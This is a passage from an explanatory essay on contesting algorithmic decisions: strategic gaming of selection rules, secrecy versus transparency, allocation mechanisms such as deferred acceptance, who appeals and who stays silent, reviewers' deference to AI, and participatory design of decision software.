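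Suppose there are 40 applicants, one at each honest mark from 50 to 89, and the top twenty deserve the bursary. With a pass mark of 70, the ten applicants with honest marks from 60 to 69 all buy enough marks to pass. The college can stop them by raising the pass mark to 80, which nobody with an honest mark below 70 can reach. But then deserving applicants with honest marks from 70 to 79 have to buy marks to pass.

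| Pass mark | Undeserving applicants who pass | Spent on coaching by undeserving applicants | Spent on coaching by deserving applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10 | £5,225 | £0 |
| 75 | 5 | £3,800 | £1,425 |
| 80 | 0 | £0 | £5,225 |

With the cutoff at 80, all the college's decisions are correct, and only people who deserved the bursary have paid for coaching. But an applicant with an honest 75 who refuses to pad her essay, or has never heard of the coaches, loses money she should have received. So does an applicant with an honest 72 who lives far from any coach, because the eight marks she needs would cost her £1,520, at £190 a mark.

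*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) proves a general version of this result. It defines "social burden" as the average effort or money that deserving people would have to spend to be sure of acceptance. Under a broad class of assumptions about how much they would have to spend, any rule that is more accurate under gaming than the rule that would be best without gaming also increases that burden. The extra burden can fall most heavily on disadvantaged groups, and the gap between groups can widen as the institution makes its rule more accurate. Milli and colleagues conclude that institutions should often choose a threshold between the two extremes. In the example, that might mean setting the threshold at 75 and accepting five undeserving applicants.

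The theory requires knowing how much money or effort it takes people to change. Hardt and colleagues get their most useful results by assuming that this amount depends only on one number for where a person starts and another for where she ends up, as when a family with 50 books buys another 50. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls this assumption strong and somewhat unrealistic. Without it, finding even a nearly optimal rule can be computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it can also be hard to find a rule that is only locally optimal, meaning that no small adjustment would improve it. A college therefore can't expect software to calculate a perfect defence against coaching.

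The college can often do better by changing what it measures. Coaches can help less with a short essay written under supervision, and the college can keep the pass mark at 70. But supervision costs money, and some good writers are slow or nervous in an exam room.

### Gaming or getting better

People can change their behaviour to satisfy a rule without gaming it. If the bursary applicants responded to the college's explanations by learning to build an argument, their marks would rise because their essays had improved, and the college should welcome that. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that strategic behaviour is socially harmful only if it makes the thing measured a worse guide to what the decision-maker cares about.

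They also point out that people may act strategically to correct an algorithm's mistakes. Suppose hiring software searches for the phrase "payroll management" and rejects a woman who wrote that she "paid 200 staff every month for six years". If she rewrites the line to include the phrase, the employer gets the right answer, even though changing only the wording looks like gaming. Someone who uses the same phrase after watching a colleague do the payroll once exploits the same weakness but makes the decision worse.

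A decision-maker can therefore ask whether she would still welcome the change if she could directly see the quality she is trying to judge. The same question helps her write explanations that are harder to game. A student told to "use longer paragraphs" could just pad the essay, but it is hard to act on "your second claim has no evidence" without improving it.

### Does gaming justify secrecy?

Governments and companies often say that they must keep their rules secret to stop people gaming them. Cofone and Strandburg think this is true much less often than claimed. To judge the risk, they would look at how closely the features in the rule match what the decision-maker wants to know, how easily people can alter those features, and whether the alterations would lead to wrong decisions. A student can easily lie about free evenings on a questionnaire but can't change her past grades. An institution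 can usually reveal a good deal without causing harmful gaming, even if it has grounds for hiding some details.

A critic could reply that AI and coaching have made gaming easier since 2019. Cofone and Strandburg argue that complicated models are hard to game, but an applicant doesn't need to understand a model if she can have a chatbot write fifty versions of her essay and test them on similar software. A coach who discovers what works can also sell it to thousands of people. These changes are a good reason to reconsider which rules are safe to publish, but they also weaken the case for secrecy. Hardt and colleagues note that information leaks and that outsiders can often work out a rule from its results, so a secret rule may be known only to people who can pay for a coach.

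Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, take a more neutral view. They describe the moves people make in response to an algorithm and the countermoves its owner makes, with examples from credit scoring, hiring, criminal investigation and the management of companies' reputations. The law encourages some of these moves and discourages others, with mixed effects on accuracy, fairness, efficiency and autonomy. This suggests judging secrecy case by case. But the decision-maker usually has the evidence needed to do so, and can exaggerate the danger of gaming at little risk to itself. It should therefore have to show how people could use a particular piece of information and how that would lead to wrong decisions.

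Openness may even benefit the decision-maker. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) compares open and secret algorithms in a mathematical model and finds a broad set of conditions under which a firm gains by being open, even though people respond strategically. This might happen if the rule rewards something useful. For example, an employer who reveals that she values a certain safety certificate may get more applicants who have learned to work safely.

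Secrecy is easiest to justify when the people trying to avoid detection are few, determined and dangerous, and the warning signs are easy to hide. Even then, random checks can partly replace it, because someone who learns that an agency audits one claim in five can't use that fact to keep their own claim from being picked.

### A right to game?

van den Boom (2025), in *The right to game AI-systems*, turns the usual worry around. If an insurer, hospital or welfare agency makes important decisions with a system that nobody outside can examine, and the official ways of objecting don't work, people should be free to experiment with it and use what they learn. The "right" is a thought experiment meant to provoke discussion rather than a proposal for a statute.

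Its main example is an imaginary dashboard for a driver whose insurer tracks her car. It would show her that hard braking makes up 35% of her risk score and driving between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. another 25%. She could move a slider and see that giving up night driving would cut her premium by 20%. The dashboard would also warn her if a factor might be unfair to people in a certain area, and let her request a review.

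Testing a system with altered applications is easiest to justify when a person has no other way to find out why it rejected her. If she applies again with one detail changed, the result may show that her postcode made the difference and give her evidence for an appeal. It would be odd to treat that as cheating if the company had refused to explain its decision.

But much of what the dashboard encourages isn't gaming. A driver who brakes more gently really is safer, so she needs information rather than a right to game. A nurse who drives home from night shifts can't use the slider, and would do better to challenge the rule about night driving. Deception is much harder to defend because it often harms other people. If some drivers fool the insurer into charging too little, it may recover the money by charging honest drivers more, even though they aren't to blame for the company's secrecy.

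Van den Boom accepts that the right would need limits. People who learn that an insurer doesn't investigate claims below a certain amount could inflate small claims to just under it. The right would therefore apply only to important decisions that score individuals, and only where a claim of trade secrecy hides inequality rather than protecting innovation. An independent body would have to decide whether a case met those conditions. Anyone who could bring a case to that body might as well ask it for an explanation or a review.

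### Making honesty pay

When people compete for places or days off, a decision-maker can choose an allocation rule that gives them no reason to lie about what they want. Marta, the nurse who wanted Christmas Eve off, had a reason to lie because the software filled as many first choices as possible before filling any second choices. Economists call this rule the Boston mechanism, after the city that used it to assign children to schools until 2005.

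In a simplified example, Marta, Tom and Lena each want one day off. There are three days available, and only one of them can be away on each day. A lottery has put Tom first, Marta second and Lena third.

| Nurse | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 24 December | 27 December | 2 January |
| Marta | 24 December | 27 December | 2 January |
| Lena | 27 December | 24 December | 2 January |

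Under the Boston mechanism, Tom gets the 24th because he has the better lottery number. Lena gets the 27th because nobody else put it first. Marta is left with 2 January. If she had pretended that the 27th was her first choice, she would have got it, because her lottery number is better than Lena's.

Deferred acceptance, which the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962, treats each assignment as provisional until the end. The software first gives Tom the 24th and Lena the 27th. It then considers Marta for her second choice, the 27th, and gives it to her instead of Lena because Marta has a better lottery number. Lena asks for the 24th, loses to Tom, and gets 2 January. Marta gets the 27th without lying, and no false ranking could get her anything better, because people don't lose priority for a day by ranking another day above it. Lena does worse than under the Boston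 mechanism, but she got the 27th there only because Marta was honest.

The guarantee holds only if Marta can rank every day, because a form with room for one choice would force her to guess again. Her priority must also come from something she can't fake. If the ward gave priority to the nurse with the greatest need, a nurse might gain by exaggerating her reasons, though not by lying about which day she preferred. The result also assumes that each nurse wants one day, whereas real staff ask for several over a year. And if nurses can trade days afterwards, one with a good lottery number might claim a popular day she doesn't want and use it to bargain.

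Deferred acceptance also wouldn't handle Ines's wish to join her friends. It works when people's rankings of places don't depend on who else gets in. Ines wants team 9 because two friends are on it, and she would want team 3 if the software moved them there.

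## Who asks, who stays silent, and who bears the cost?

Random checks and better allocation rules deal with people who ask for more than they should, but some people with a good case never ask. If most requests come from confident people with free time and helpful friends, a right to ask will shift good outcomes towards them, even if reviewers treat every request alike. An institution that refuses all requests leaves its mistakes uncorrected, but it doesn't favour people who ask.

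### Who gets a better grade by asking

Li and Zafar tested part of this objection in *Ask and You Shall Receive?* (2023), using 1,341,552 course grades from Colorado State University, recorded from 2010 to 2016. Instructors, not software, gave the grades and later changed 6,225 of them, or 0.46%. About 95% of the changes were improvements. Men received an improvement on 0.479% of their grades and women on 0.404%, so men's grades were 18.6% more likely to be improved. The gap hardly shrank after accounting for students' marks and departments. At the men's rate, women would have had about 540 more improved grades over the seven years.

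Li and Zafar's surveys suggest that instructors didn't simply favour men, a possibility the records leave open because they don't show who asked. Of 1,295 students, 41% of the men and 39% of the women had asked for a better grade at least once, but the men had asked in more courses, an estimated 1.12 on average against 0.97. At the end of term, 32% of men's requests and 31% of women's led to a better final grade. Women found asking more stressful, rating it 5.0 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.9 for men. Women who hadn't asked were also more likely to say that they feared embarrassment or punishment.

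In an experiment, 516 students took a 20-question quiz for money. The software scored three of the questions unreliably, so the result was more often too low than too high. Students then chose whether they would ask for their true score at each of ten prices, from paying $3.50 to receiving $1. Men and women asked about equally often when asking was free or when they were offered money to ask. When asking cost 50 cents, 47% of men and 36% of women asked.

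At 50 cents, a correction was worth buying on average. The true score was on average about 0.7 points higher than the displayed one for women and 0.9 for men. Each point earned 50 cents and a chance of reaching a $2 bonus, so a correction was worth very roughly 65 cents to a woman and 85 cents to a man. Men had more to gain because they had done better on the quiz, which may explain part of the gender gap in asking. The published paper attributes almost a third of the gap to differences in beliefs and personality. At prices above $1, though, men's readiness to ask made them more likely than women to end up with less money.

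These results weaken the case for fees. In Shavell's model, a fee keeps out people with weak cases, but in the experiment it also kept out people who doubted themselves, whether or not their score was wrong. A refundable deposit, or a charge for unsuccessful rescores like the one in Texas, has the same drawback, because people will risk the money only if they expect to win.

But making requests free wouldn't be enough. Colorado State's records show a gap in grade changes even though students there didn't have to bid for regrades, as participants in the experiment did. The stress of asking may have deterred some of them. Li and Zafar recommend that instructors state their policy openly. They cite a field experiment with job advertisements in which men were more likely than women to negotiate, except when the advertisement said pay was negotiable. A university could similarly add a line under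 every grade explaining how to ask for a review and stating that asking won't count against the student.

### What keeps people from appealing

Gender is only one of the differences that matter. *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2024) studied people with much more at stake. It covered applications for public housing and rent vouchers around Boston, and applications for free land deeds near Chennai in southern India from the Irula, an Indigenous community with a long history of poverty and displacement. People made the decisions in both places without algorithms, but the obstacles to challenging those decisions would probably remain if software took over.

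One applicant near Boston, an immigrant from El Salvador, didn't want to appeal when the housing authority denied her priority. She was grateful to be in the country and didn't want to cause trouble. A case manager talked her through the appeal, and she won. She still didn't understand why the authority had turned her down, and she said she wouldn't appeal again because "I don't wanna bother anybody". A better explanation might not have helped her much, because she needed someone she trusted who could understand it and act on it.

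In India, families had reason to fear officials. Residents of one village said a local leader had pushed them down the housing list because they hadn't supported him in an election. Applying also meant losing a day's pay to travel to an office, where officials might later deny receiving the application. Coordinators from a local charity, who were Irula themselves, told families to keep copies, and asked officials to sign and date a copy at each follow-up visit. Several families would sign a letter together so that no one had to complain alone.

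Lawyers in the Boston area helped people present the facts that supported their cases. A tenant about to lose her housing might apologise and promise that it won't happen again. A lawyer would explain that she is being treated for anxiety and depression and that her doctor will review her medication, which gives the authority a reason to let her stay. Without that help, the tenant might leave out these facts, and a reviewer could reject a good case.

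The director of one housing authority said that people sometimes appealed only to have someone explain what their application needed. Staff could have prevented both the refusal and the appeal by asking for the missing information first. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins*, a summary of the research, describes a rule of this kind, which required staff to let applicants explain the circumstances of a criminal record before refusing them because of it.

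Few people answered those letters, and staff wondered whether the letters had arrived. One employee waited a few extra days before refusing applicants who lived in shelters, because they didn't check their post regularly. She also used Google Translate to write to people she knew didn't speak English. Applicants whose files went to somebody else might not get either kind of help.

The study can't show how many appeals these practices prevented. It may also overstate how often people find help, because the researchers reached many participants through lawyers, case managers and the Indian charity. People who gave up without telling anyone would be much harder to reach.

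In a survey by Myers West, described by Lyons and colleagues, 245 of 519 social media users chose not to appeal. Some didn't know how, and others didn't expect an answer. Economy for Everyone's *AI and Claims & Eligibility Systems* cites figures from the health research group KFF on Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that many older Americans use. Patients appealed 11.5% of refusals to approve treatment in advance, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded.

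At those rates, 1,000 refusals lead to 115 appeals and about 93 successes, while 885 refusals go unchallenged. As with the Texas rescores, the success rate isn't an error rate for the unchallenged cases. But if only 15% of the unchallenged refusals were mistakes, about 133 people went without treatment that their insurer should have approved, more than the 93 or so who won.

### When the right to appeal is empty

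A person who overcomes all these obstacles may still have little chance of winning. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists five ways a challenge to an automated decision can fail.

| What goes wrong | Example | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | An applicant gets a rejection without a reason | A duty to give reasons |
| Explanation without evidence | A lender cites "insufficient credit history", but the applicant can't check its assessment | Access to the data and to similar cases, or a chance to test the system |
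| Evidence without a forum | A platform tells a user when it removed a post but accepts no appeals | A compulsory appeals process |
| A forum without standards | Reviewers can decide however they like | Published criteria and past decisions |
| Standards without remedies | A credit bureau admits a mistake but doesn't correct the record | A duty to put mistakes right |

The list is useful because solving one problem may only reveal the next. A company can send every rejected applicant a clear explanation and still give them no way to show that it is wrong. According to Stewart, most research and regulation deal with the first problem.

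Stewart also collected 168 legal disputes about algorithms from 2012 to 2025. Among those that had ended, people who obtained at least some evidence about the system won 101 of 109, while people who obtained none won 1 of 11. Stewart acknowledges that this doesn't prove the evidence caused the wins. Lawyers tend to take strong cases, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure in them. Stewart also counted people as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim, which is easier for someone with a good case.

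Government agencies and well-funded campaign groups obtained evidence in all 85 of their completed cases, so all 11 cases without evidence involved people with fewer resources. Stewart proposes letting anyone who receives a harmful decision run up to 50 altered versions of their case through the software. This would be much cheaper than a lawsuit, but people who know which details to change would benefit most. An adviser or a standard set of tests could help everyone else.

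Human reviewers may also trust the machine too much. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong mark. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that AI had. More than 1,300 teachers in Greece took part, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. When the mark was too generous, its stated source made little difference. When it was too harsh, teachers were less likely to correct it if they thought it came from AI, and the remaining unfairness was 22% greater. For example, if teachers had left a colleague's harsh marks 5 points too low on average, they would have left the AI's about 6 points too low.

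This is a problem for appeals, which are nearly always about harsh marks. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology deferred the most, and a school might well choose them to review its software. But no student had complained in this experiment, and a teacher may look harder after reading a specific objection. Schools could avoid the problem by not telling the second marker what the first mark was or who gave it.

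Deference can also spread bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, they picked white and non-white candidates equally often. When the recommendations favoured one group, people followed them up to 90% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor changed their choices.

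Reviewers don't always defer to the software. *CoGrader* (2025) reports that instructors who tried an AI grading tool changed or overrode about 64% of its scores and comments on some measures. But they were doing the grading themselves, with a tool designed to keep them involved. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites several studies in which people often overrode the software. It also warns that overriding isn't always an improvement. In one study of sentencing, race was among the factors that predicted when judges departed from the algorithm's advice.

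An institution can't tell from the number of overrides whether its human reviews work. It could test its reviewers by slipping in a few cases with known mistakes, some too harsh and some too generous, and counting how many they correct.

### Costs to reviewers and bystanders

Every review takes someone's time, even when it is free to request. Li and Zafar also surveyed 154 instructors, who said that 11.2% of their students asked for a better grade during the term and 5.9% at the end. In a class of 120, that would be about 20 requests. At 20 minutes each, they would take nearly seven hours that the lecturer might otherwise have spent on feedback for everyone. The survey included only instructors who had received such requests, so the typical burden may be lighter.

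Delay is another burden. Suppose a reviewer can handle ten cases a week and receives twelve. After 25 weeks, 50 people are waiting, and a newcomer will wait five weeks. A worker who wants a warning removed from her file may be able to wait that long, but one whose pay has stopped can't. The reviewer should therefore start with the people whom waiting would harm most, even if others asked first. Lack of access to evidence may also lengthen disputes. In Stewart's collection, 17 of the 28 cases without access were still unresolved, compared with 31 of the 140 with access.

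Appeals can hurt people who have nothing to do with the dispute. The Boston-area housing authorities generally gave applicants ten days to answer a letter, partly so that homes wouldn't stand empty. That is very little time for someone in a shelter. But if an authority kept a flat empty for 30 days during each of 12 appeals a year, it would lose 360 days of housing that another family could have used. It could instead let the next family move in and promise the appellant the next suitable flat if she wins, so that she would wait longer but nobody would have to move out.

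This doesn't work when people want one particular thing. In one of the Indian villages, families wanted land that outsiders had already bought. Officials offered them plots elsewhere, but the families feared that moving would break up their community. Giving them the land they wanted would mean taking it from its current owners.

Correcting one student's mark can hurt another. Suppose a university gives scholarships to the students with the ten highest marks. The student in eleventh place asks for a review, gains two marks and moves up to ninth. The student who was tenth now loses her scholarship, although nobody has found anything wrong with her work, and she may already have turned down another offer. Since the university made the mistake, it should pay for an eleventh scholarship if it can. Otherwise, it can announce provisional results and allow two weeks for review requests before awarding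 the scholarships.

The case for protecting bystanders is stronger when nobody has made a mistake. If a nurse has bought train tickets for her Saturday off, a colleague who simply prefers that Saturday should need her consent to take it.

### One case or the whole rule

Lyons and colleagues point out that reviews of individual decisions may not reveal a fault that affects many people, such as a bias in the algorithm. The process for handling complaints can make this worse. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines a city's benefits system that sends each complaint to the caseworker who handled the case. According to the system's documents, nobody tracked its error rates. If ten caseworkers each correct one mistake, they may not realise that the same fault caused all ten, and the developers won't know to fix it.

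Individual appeals can help keep a bad rule in place. The people most able to campaign against it are also the most likely to win exceptions for themselves, and they then have less reason to keep campaigning. In India, a group of women whose husbands had disappeared couldn't get widows' benefits because they had no death certificates. After they protested together and attracted press attention, the official in charge gave them the cards they needed. Karusala and colleagues could not tell whether such exceptions would become policy for women who later found themselves in the same position.

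Comparing appeals can still expose a bad rule, as it might have done in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) proposes a method that uses individuals' reports to find groups that suffer more harm than others. In tests on reports of vaccine side effects and on mortgage decisions, the method correctly identified the groups that were worse off from comparatively few reports.

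The method needs assumptions about who reports harm, because complaint counts can mislead when some groups complain less than others. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 50 people in one district and 100 in another of the same size. Half of the first group complain, but only a fifth of the second, perhaps because fewer of them speak the bank's language. The bank receives 25 complaints from the first district and 20 from the second, so it may investigate the wrong one. It could estimate the true numbers by reviewing a random sample of refusals in each district. If the second district had produced more complaints even though its residents are less likely to complain, the bank would have had strong grounds for concern without a sample.

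Collecting complaints isn't enough if nobody has to act on them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes a large database of complaints about banks and lenders. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) reports no known enforcement action or law that resulted from insights in the database, and suggests this is because the bureau concentrates on resolving individual complaints. Health authorities, by contrast, have used pooled reports about vaccines to update their guidelines.

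### Reaching people who don't ask

Suppose an agency turns down 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. A faulty formula caused 60 of the mistakes, and missing personal facts caused the other 40. A reviewer corrects 80% of the wrong refusals she sees. The table compares several remedies, using invented figures for how many of the wronged people would ask.

| Remedy | Wronged people who ask | Wrong refusals corrected |
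|---|---|---|
| Requests with a fee | 15 of 100 | 12 |
| Free requests | 30 of 100 | 24 |
| Free requests and help from advisers | 50 of 100 | 40 |
| Automatic review of every refusal | Nobody needs to | 80 |
| Correcting the formula for everyone, plus free requests and advisers | 20 of the remaining 40 | 76 |

Automatic review corrects the most mistakes here, but somebody has to read all 1,000 files. If the reviewer also overturns 10% of correct refusals, she will approve 90 people who don't qualify. It makes more sense to review automatically only where mistakes are likely or especially harmful, as Texas now does for pupils one point short of the next level. Harvard CRCS suggests a similar rule for benefits, in which software would prompt applicants near the cutoff for more information.

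Advisers reach people whom a free form would not, and they can spot good arguments that those people didn't know they had. Seattle's drivers had a union to represent them, but such help is often scarce. Around Boston, most legal services for housing focused on people about to lose their homes, which left few to help those whose applications had failed. Refusal letters there already listed legal services, yet many people never called. Harvard CRCS recommends asking applicants whether they would like an adviser to contact them, so that a nervous person only has to say yes. The agency could pay for the advisers, but it shouldn't be able to choose or fire them, since their job is to argue against it.

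Correcting the formula does almost as much good as reviewing every file, with far fewer reviews, and it helps people who never knew anything was wrong. According to Stewart, California similarly reversed mass lockouts linked to fraud checks at its benefits agency in 2021, after a public outcry and pressure from legislators, even though the people affected had no access to evidence about the system. But a fault that quietly harms a few hundred people is unlikely to cause an outcry. An agency that finds a shared fault through one person's appeal should therefore have to look for everyone else the fault affected and correct their cases without waiting for them to ask.

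A faulty formula may also have paid some people too much. If the agency demanded the money back, people who had spent it in good faith would pay for the agency's mistake, and anyone who noticed a fault would have a reason to keep quiet to protect a neighbour who had been overpaid. The agency can usually avoid both problems by repaying those who lost money and, for everyone else, applying the corrected formula only to future payments.

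## How can affected people help to set the rules?

Ines can request a change only if her lecturer allows such requests, and the lecturer also decides which grounds count, who reviews requests and how long students have to make them. If the lecturer accepts only requests about wrong data, Ines can't mention her father. Students therefore have as much reason to want a say in the rules for requests as in the rules for forming teams.

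### From being told to holding power

In 1969 the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein described participation as a ladder with eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials only try to win people over or change their attitudes. On the next three, people may be heard, but nobody has to act on what they say. Only the top three give people real power. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) point out that the ladder came out of American conflicts over urban renewal and civil rights. They think that researchers who turned it into a guide for designers lost its main point, which is that people need power the institution can't take away.

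The table applies the ladder to the rules for changing teams.

| Rung | What the lecturer might do |
|---|---|
| Manipulation | Pick a few friendly students to endorse rules she has already written |
| Therapy | Hold a session to help students accept their teams |
| Informing | Announce that only data errors count, that she reviews requests herself, and that students have three days |
| Consultation | Ask for comments on those rules, then decide alone |
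| Placation | Give one student a seat on a committee with four staff |
| Partnership | Adopt rules only if she and the students' representatives both agree |
| Delegated power | Let the class choose the grounds and the deadline, within limits she sets |
| Citizen control | Let students run the whole process, including choosing the reviewer |

Giving students more power over the rules isn't always better, and the right amount may differ for each part. Students know best what goes wrong in teams, so they should help to choose the grounds for a request, but a majority shouldn't be able to remove a ground that protects a few disabled classmates. Students also have a good claim to a veto over who becomes the reviewer, because otherwise the lecturer can appoint herself. The lecturer knows better than students how many requests she can answer in a week, so consulting them may be enough when setting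 the deadline.

### What people say when someone asks them

Interviews are a simple way to find out what people want from a review. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes for short stays. They asked about software that Amsterdam had proposed for finding illegal holiday rentals. When somebody reported an address, the software would estimate the chance that the owner was breaking the rules, and staff would decide whether to investigate. The city had not started using it by January 2024.

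Each participant read an invented letter that accused them of renting illegally and mentioned a fine of up to €21,750. They then read a sheet about the software and discussed what they would do. The researchers found that participants needed help in making sense of the decision, support in contesting it, and clarity about who was responsible for mistakes.

All the participants first wanted to know why the city had flagged them. The sheet listed factors such as "street code +3.87", which didn't tell them what they had done wrong. "Don't give me these numbers," one said. Those who knew little about AI mostly had no use for details of how the software worked, while those with experience of fairness in AI wanted to question how the city had built it.

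Many participants wanted help from an independent third party, ideally someone with legal and technical knowledge. They expected to clear up their own cases alone, but thought a challenge to the software itself would work better if many people joined it. They also thought it unfair that innocent people had to correct the software's mistakes. One wanted city employees to contest the software's results "before they send you the letter".

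That last suggestion would change the rules for requests considerably, because the city would have to speak to people before warning them. It would not have come up in a survey that covered only whether six weeks was long enough to object. But the interviews gave participants no power over Amsterdam's plans. All the participants had degrees, the accusation was imaginary, and a few admitted they wouldn't normally have read the information sheet. They also all let out homes, whereas neighbours kept awake by tourists might have asked for a faster process with fewer chances to object.

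### Building a model of each person's judgement

People can also vote on criteria, as students did in the LIFT experiment, but a vote for both "timetables" and "skills" doesn't settle what to do when they conflict. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, tried to capture such trade-offs in software for 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Staff dispatchers chose which organisation got each donation, and each handled more than 100 donations on a busy day. A fifth of the organisations received 70% of the donations, often because they were convenient. The charity wanted to share food more evenly, but that could mean longer drives for volunteers.

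Over a year, 23 participants from among the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations helped to design a new system:

1. **Choosing the factors.** The researchers drew on earlier interviews to select eight factors, including travel time, local poverty and the number of weeks since an organisation last received food.
2. **Modelling each person.** Participants chose between 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients. From these choices, the software estimated how much weight each person gave to each factor. Many also wrote their own scoring rule, compared it with the software's model, and chose the one that represented them better.
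3. **Combining the models.** For each donation, every person's model ranks the possible recipients, and a voting rule combines the rankings.
4. **Explaining the result.** A dispatcher sees the top twelve organisations, the reasons for their positions and how each group ranked them, then makes the final choice.

In the second step, a recipient's score is *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …, where each *x* is a factor and each *β* is the weight the person gives it. Suppose a volunteer gives poverty a weight of 3 and travel time a weight of −2, with both factors measured from 0 to 1. A shelter with 0.8 for poverty and 0.5 for travel time scores 2.4 − 1 = 1.4. A pantry with 0.3 for poverty and 0.1 for travel time scores 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so her model ranks the shelter higher.

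Of the fifteen people who completed every stage, ten chose the software's model and five chose their own rule. One of the five kept his rule because he thought policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case reactions, even though it predicted only 76% of his choices in a test, against 90% for the software's model. A staff member gave priority to poverty and income when she wrote a rule, but to travel time when she compared pairs. The way researchers ask for people's opinions can therefore affect which opinions they record.

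### Who gets how many votes

The voting rule, called the Borda count, gives an option more points the higher a voter ranks it. With three options, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and third place none. Participants thought that groups should have different amounts of influence, and on average gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%.

An invented donation shows how much these shares matter.

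| Group | Votes | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Nearby pantry | Youth club | Distant shelter |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | Distant shelter | Youth club | Nearby pantry |
| Volunteers | 19 | Distant shelter | Nearby pantry | Youth club |
| Donors | 11 | Distant shelter | Nearby pantry | Youth club |

The pantry gets 46 × 2 + 19 + 11 = 122 points, the shelter gets 54 × 2 = 108, and the youth club gets 70. The pantry wins, although three of the four groups put the shelter first. If every group had 25 votes, the shelter would beat the pantry by 150 points to 100.

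Participants chose these shares of the vote themselves, and most thought staff should have the largest because staff understood the whole operation. But the study included only three staff, so each had about 15 votes, while each of the eight people from recipient organisations had three. An organisation could easily call a system like this democratic while keeping most of the control.

Lee and colleagues think that participants could hardly gain by misrepresenting their views, because each participant's model affects many unpredictable decisions. This argument is less convincing for factors that stay the same, such as a pantry's size. A large pantry whose model always favored larger pantries would gain a little each time, though one model with 3% of the votes couldn't do much alone.

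### Did it improve the decisions?

The researchers ran the finished system on 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its choices with those of the dispatchers.

| Measure | Dispatchers | WeBuildAI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the areas that received food | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

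These results are good, but they don't show that participation caused them. The study compared the software with busy dispatchers who tended to remember the same organisations. Software that the charity's staff had designed alone might also have done better than the dispatchers, especially if it considered who hadn't received food recently. The simulation also applied only some of the constraints that dispatchers face.

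Participants said that taking part made them trust the system and the charity more. One volunteer, however, trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied widely. One employee suspected that the charity had been hearing mainly from people who complained.

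The people who ate the food did not take part. The researchers reasoned that these recipients knew little about how the charity worked, and the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at pantries and shelters represented them instead.

The charity now uses a simpler tool, Suggested Nonprofits, which Food Rescue Hero introduced in 2024. According to Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution*, research with Lee helped to identify the factors the tool uses. It removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, then moves the others up the list if they are nearby or haven't received anything recently. It leaves out local food insecurity because the data have gaps. Food Rescue Hero's description mentions no personal models or votes, so participants seem to have influenced which factors the tool uses but no longer decide how much each one counts.

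Ridge reports in *People Over Algorithms* that the number of donations doubled after the launch at the quarter of sites that had received the fewest. Some of that rise might have happened anyway, since sites often do better the year after an unusually poor one.

### Bargaining for binding rules

An organisation can ignore an interview or replace a voting system more easily than it can ignore a union. Union representatives collect members' complaints, turn them into proposed rules and negotiate until both sides sign an agreement. For example, they might demand that the employer not dismiss anyone over a software warning until a manager has heard that person's side. If the employer later breaks the agreement, the union can file a grievance or, where the law allows, call a strike.

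Participatory design began in Scandinavian workplaces. Pandey and Saxena describe a project there called UTOPIA, which produced a legal agreement backed by trade unions. They argue that participation mattered because the unions were independent of the institution whose decisions they wanted to influence.

Uber drivers helped to negotiate the Washington agreement on driver appeals, which gave them a binding procedure except when the company accused them of the most serious misconduct. Bargaining can win protections for affected people, but a union may accept a deal that helps most of its members and leaves a few unprotected.

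Students can negotiate through a students' union, but they usually have less to bargain with than workers, and their representatives soon graduate. Students would probably do better to seek one rule for the whole university than to negotiate with each lecturer. The rule might give every student a week to request a change and require a reviewer from another course to consider the request.

### A framework for contestable systems

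People who get a say need to know what to ask for. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) reviews research published from 2016 to 2021 and identifies five features that a system should have and six practices for the people who develop and run it.

| Type | Element | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Built-in safeguards | A second, independent program checks each decision, and a person looks at any disagreement |
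| Feature | Interactive control | Staff can correct a result or add facts the software lacks |
| Feature | Explanations | The person learns how the software reached the decision and why the organisation thinks it justified |
| Feature | Requests for human review | A reviewer with the power to change the decision discusses it with the person |
| Feature | Tools for outside scrutiny | Campaigners can see how well the system performs for different groups |
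| Practice | Safeguards before development | The organisation predicts harms and settles who can contest what |
| Practice | Open argument during design | Affected people dispute the choice of data and aims |
| Practice | Checks during development | Developers test for bias and have time to act on feedback |
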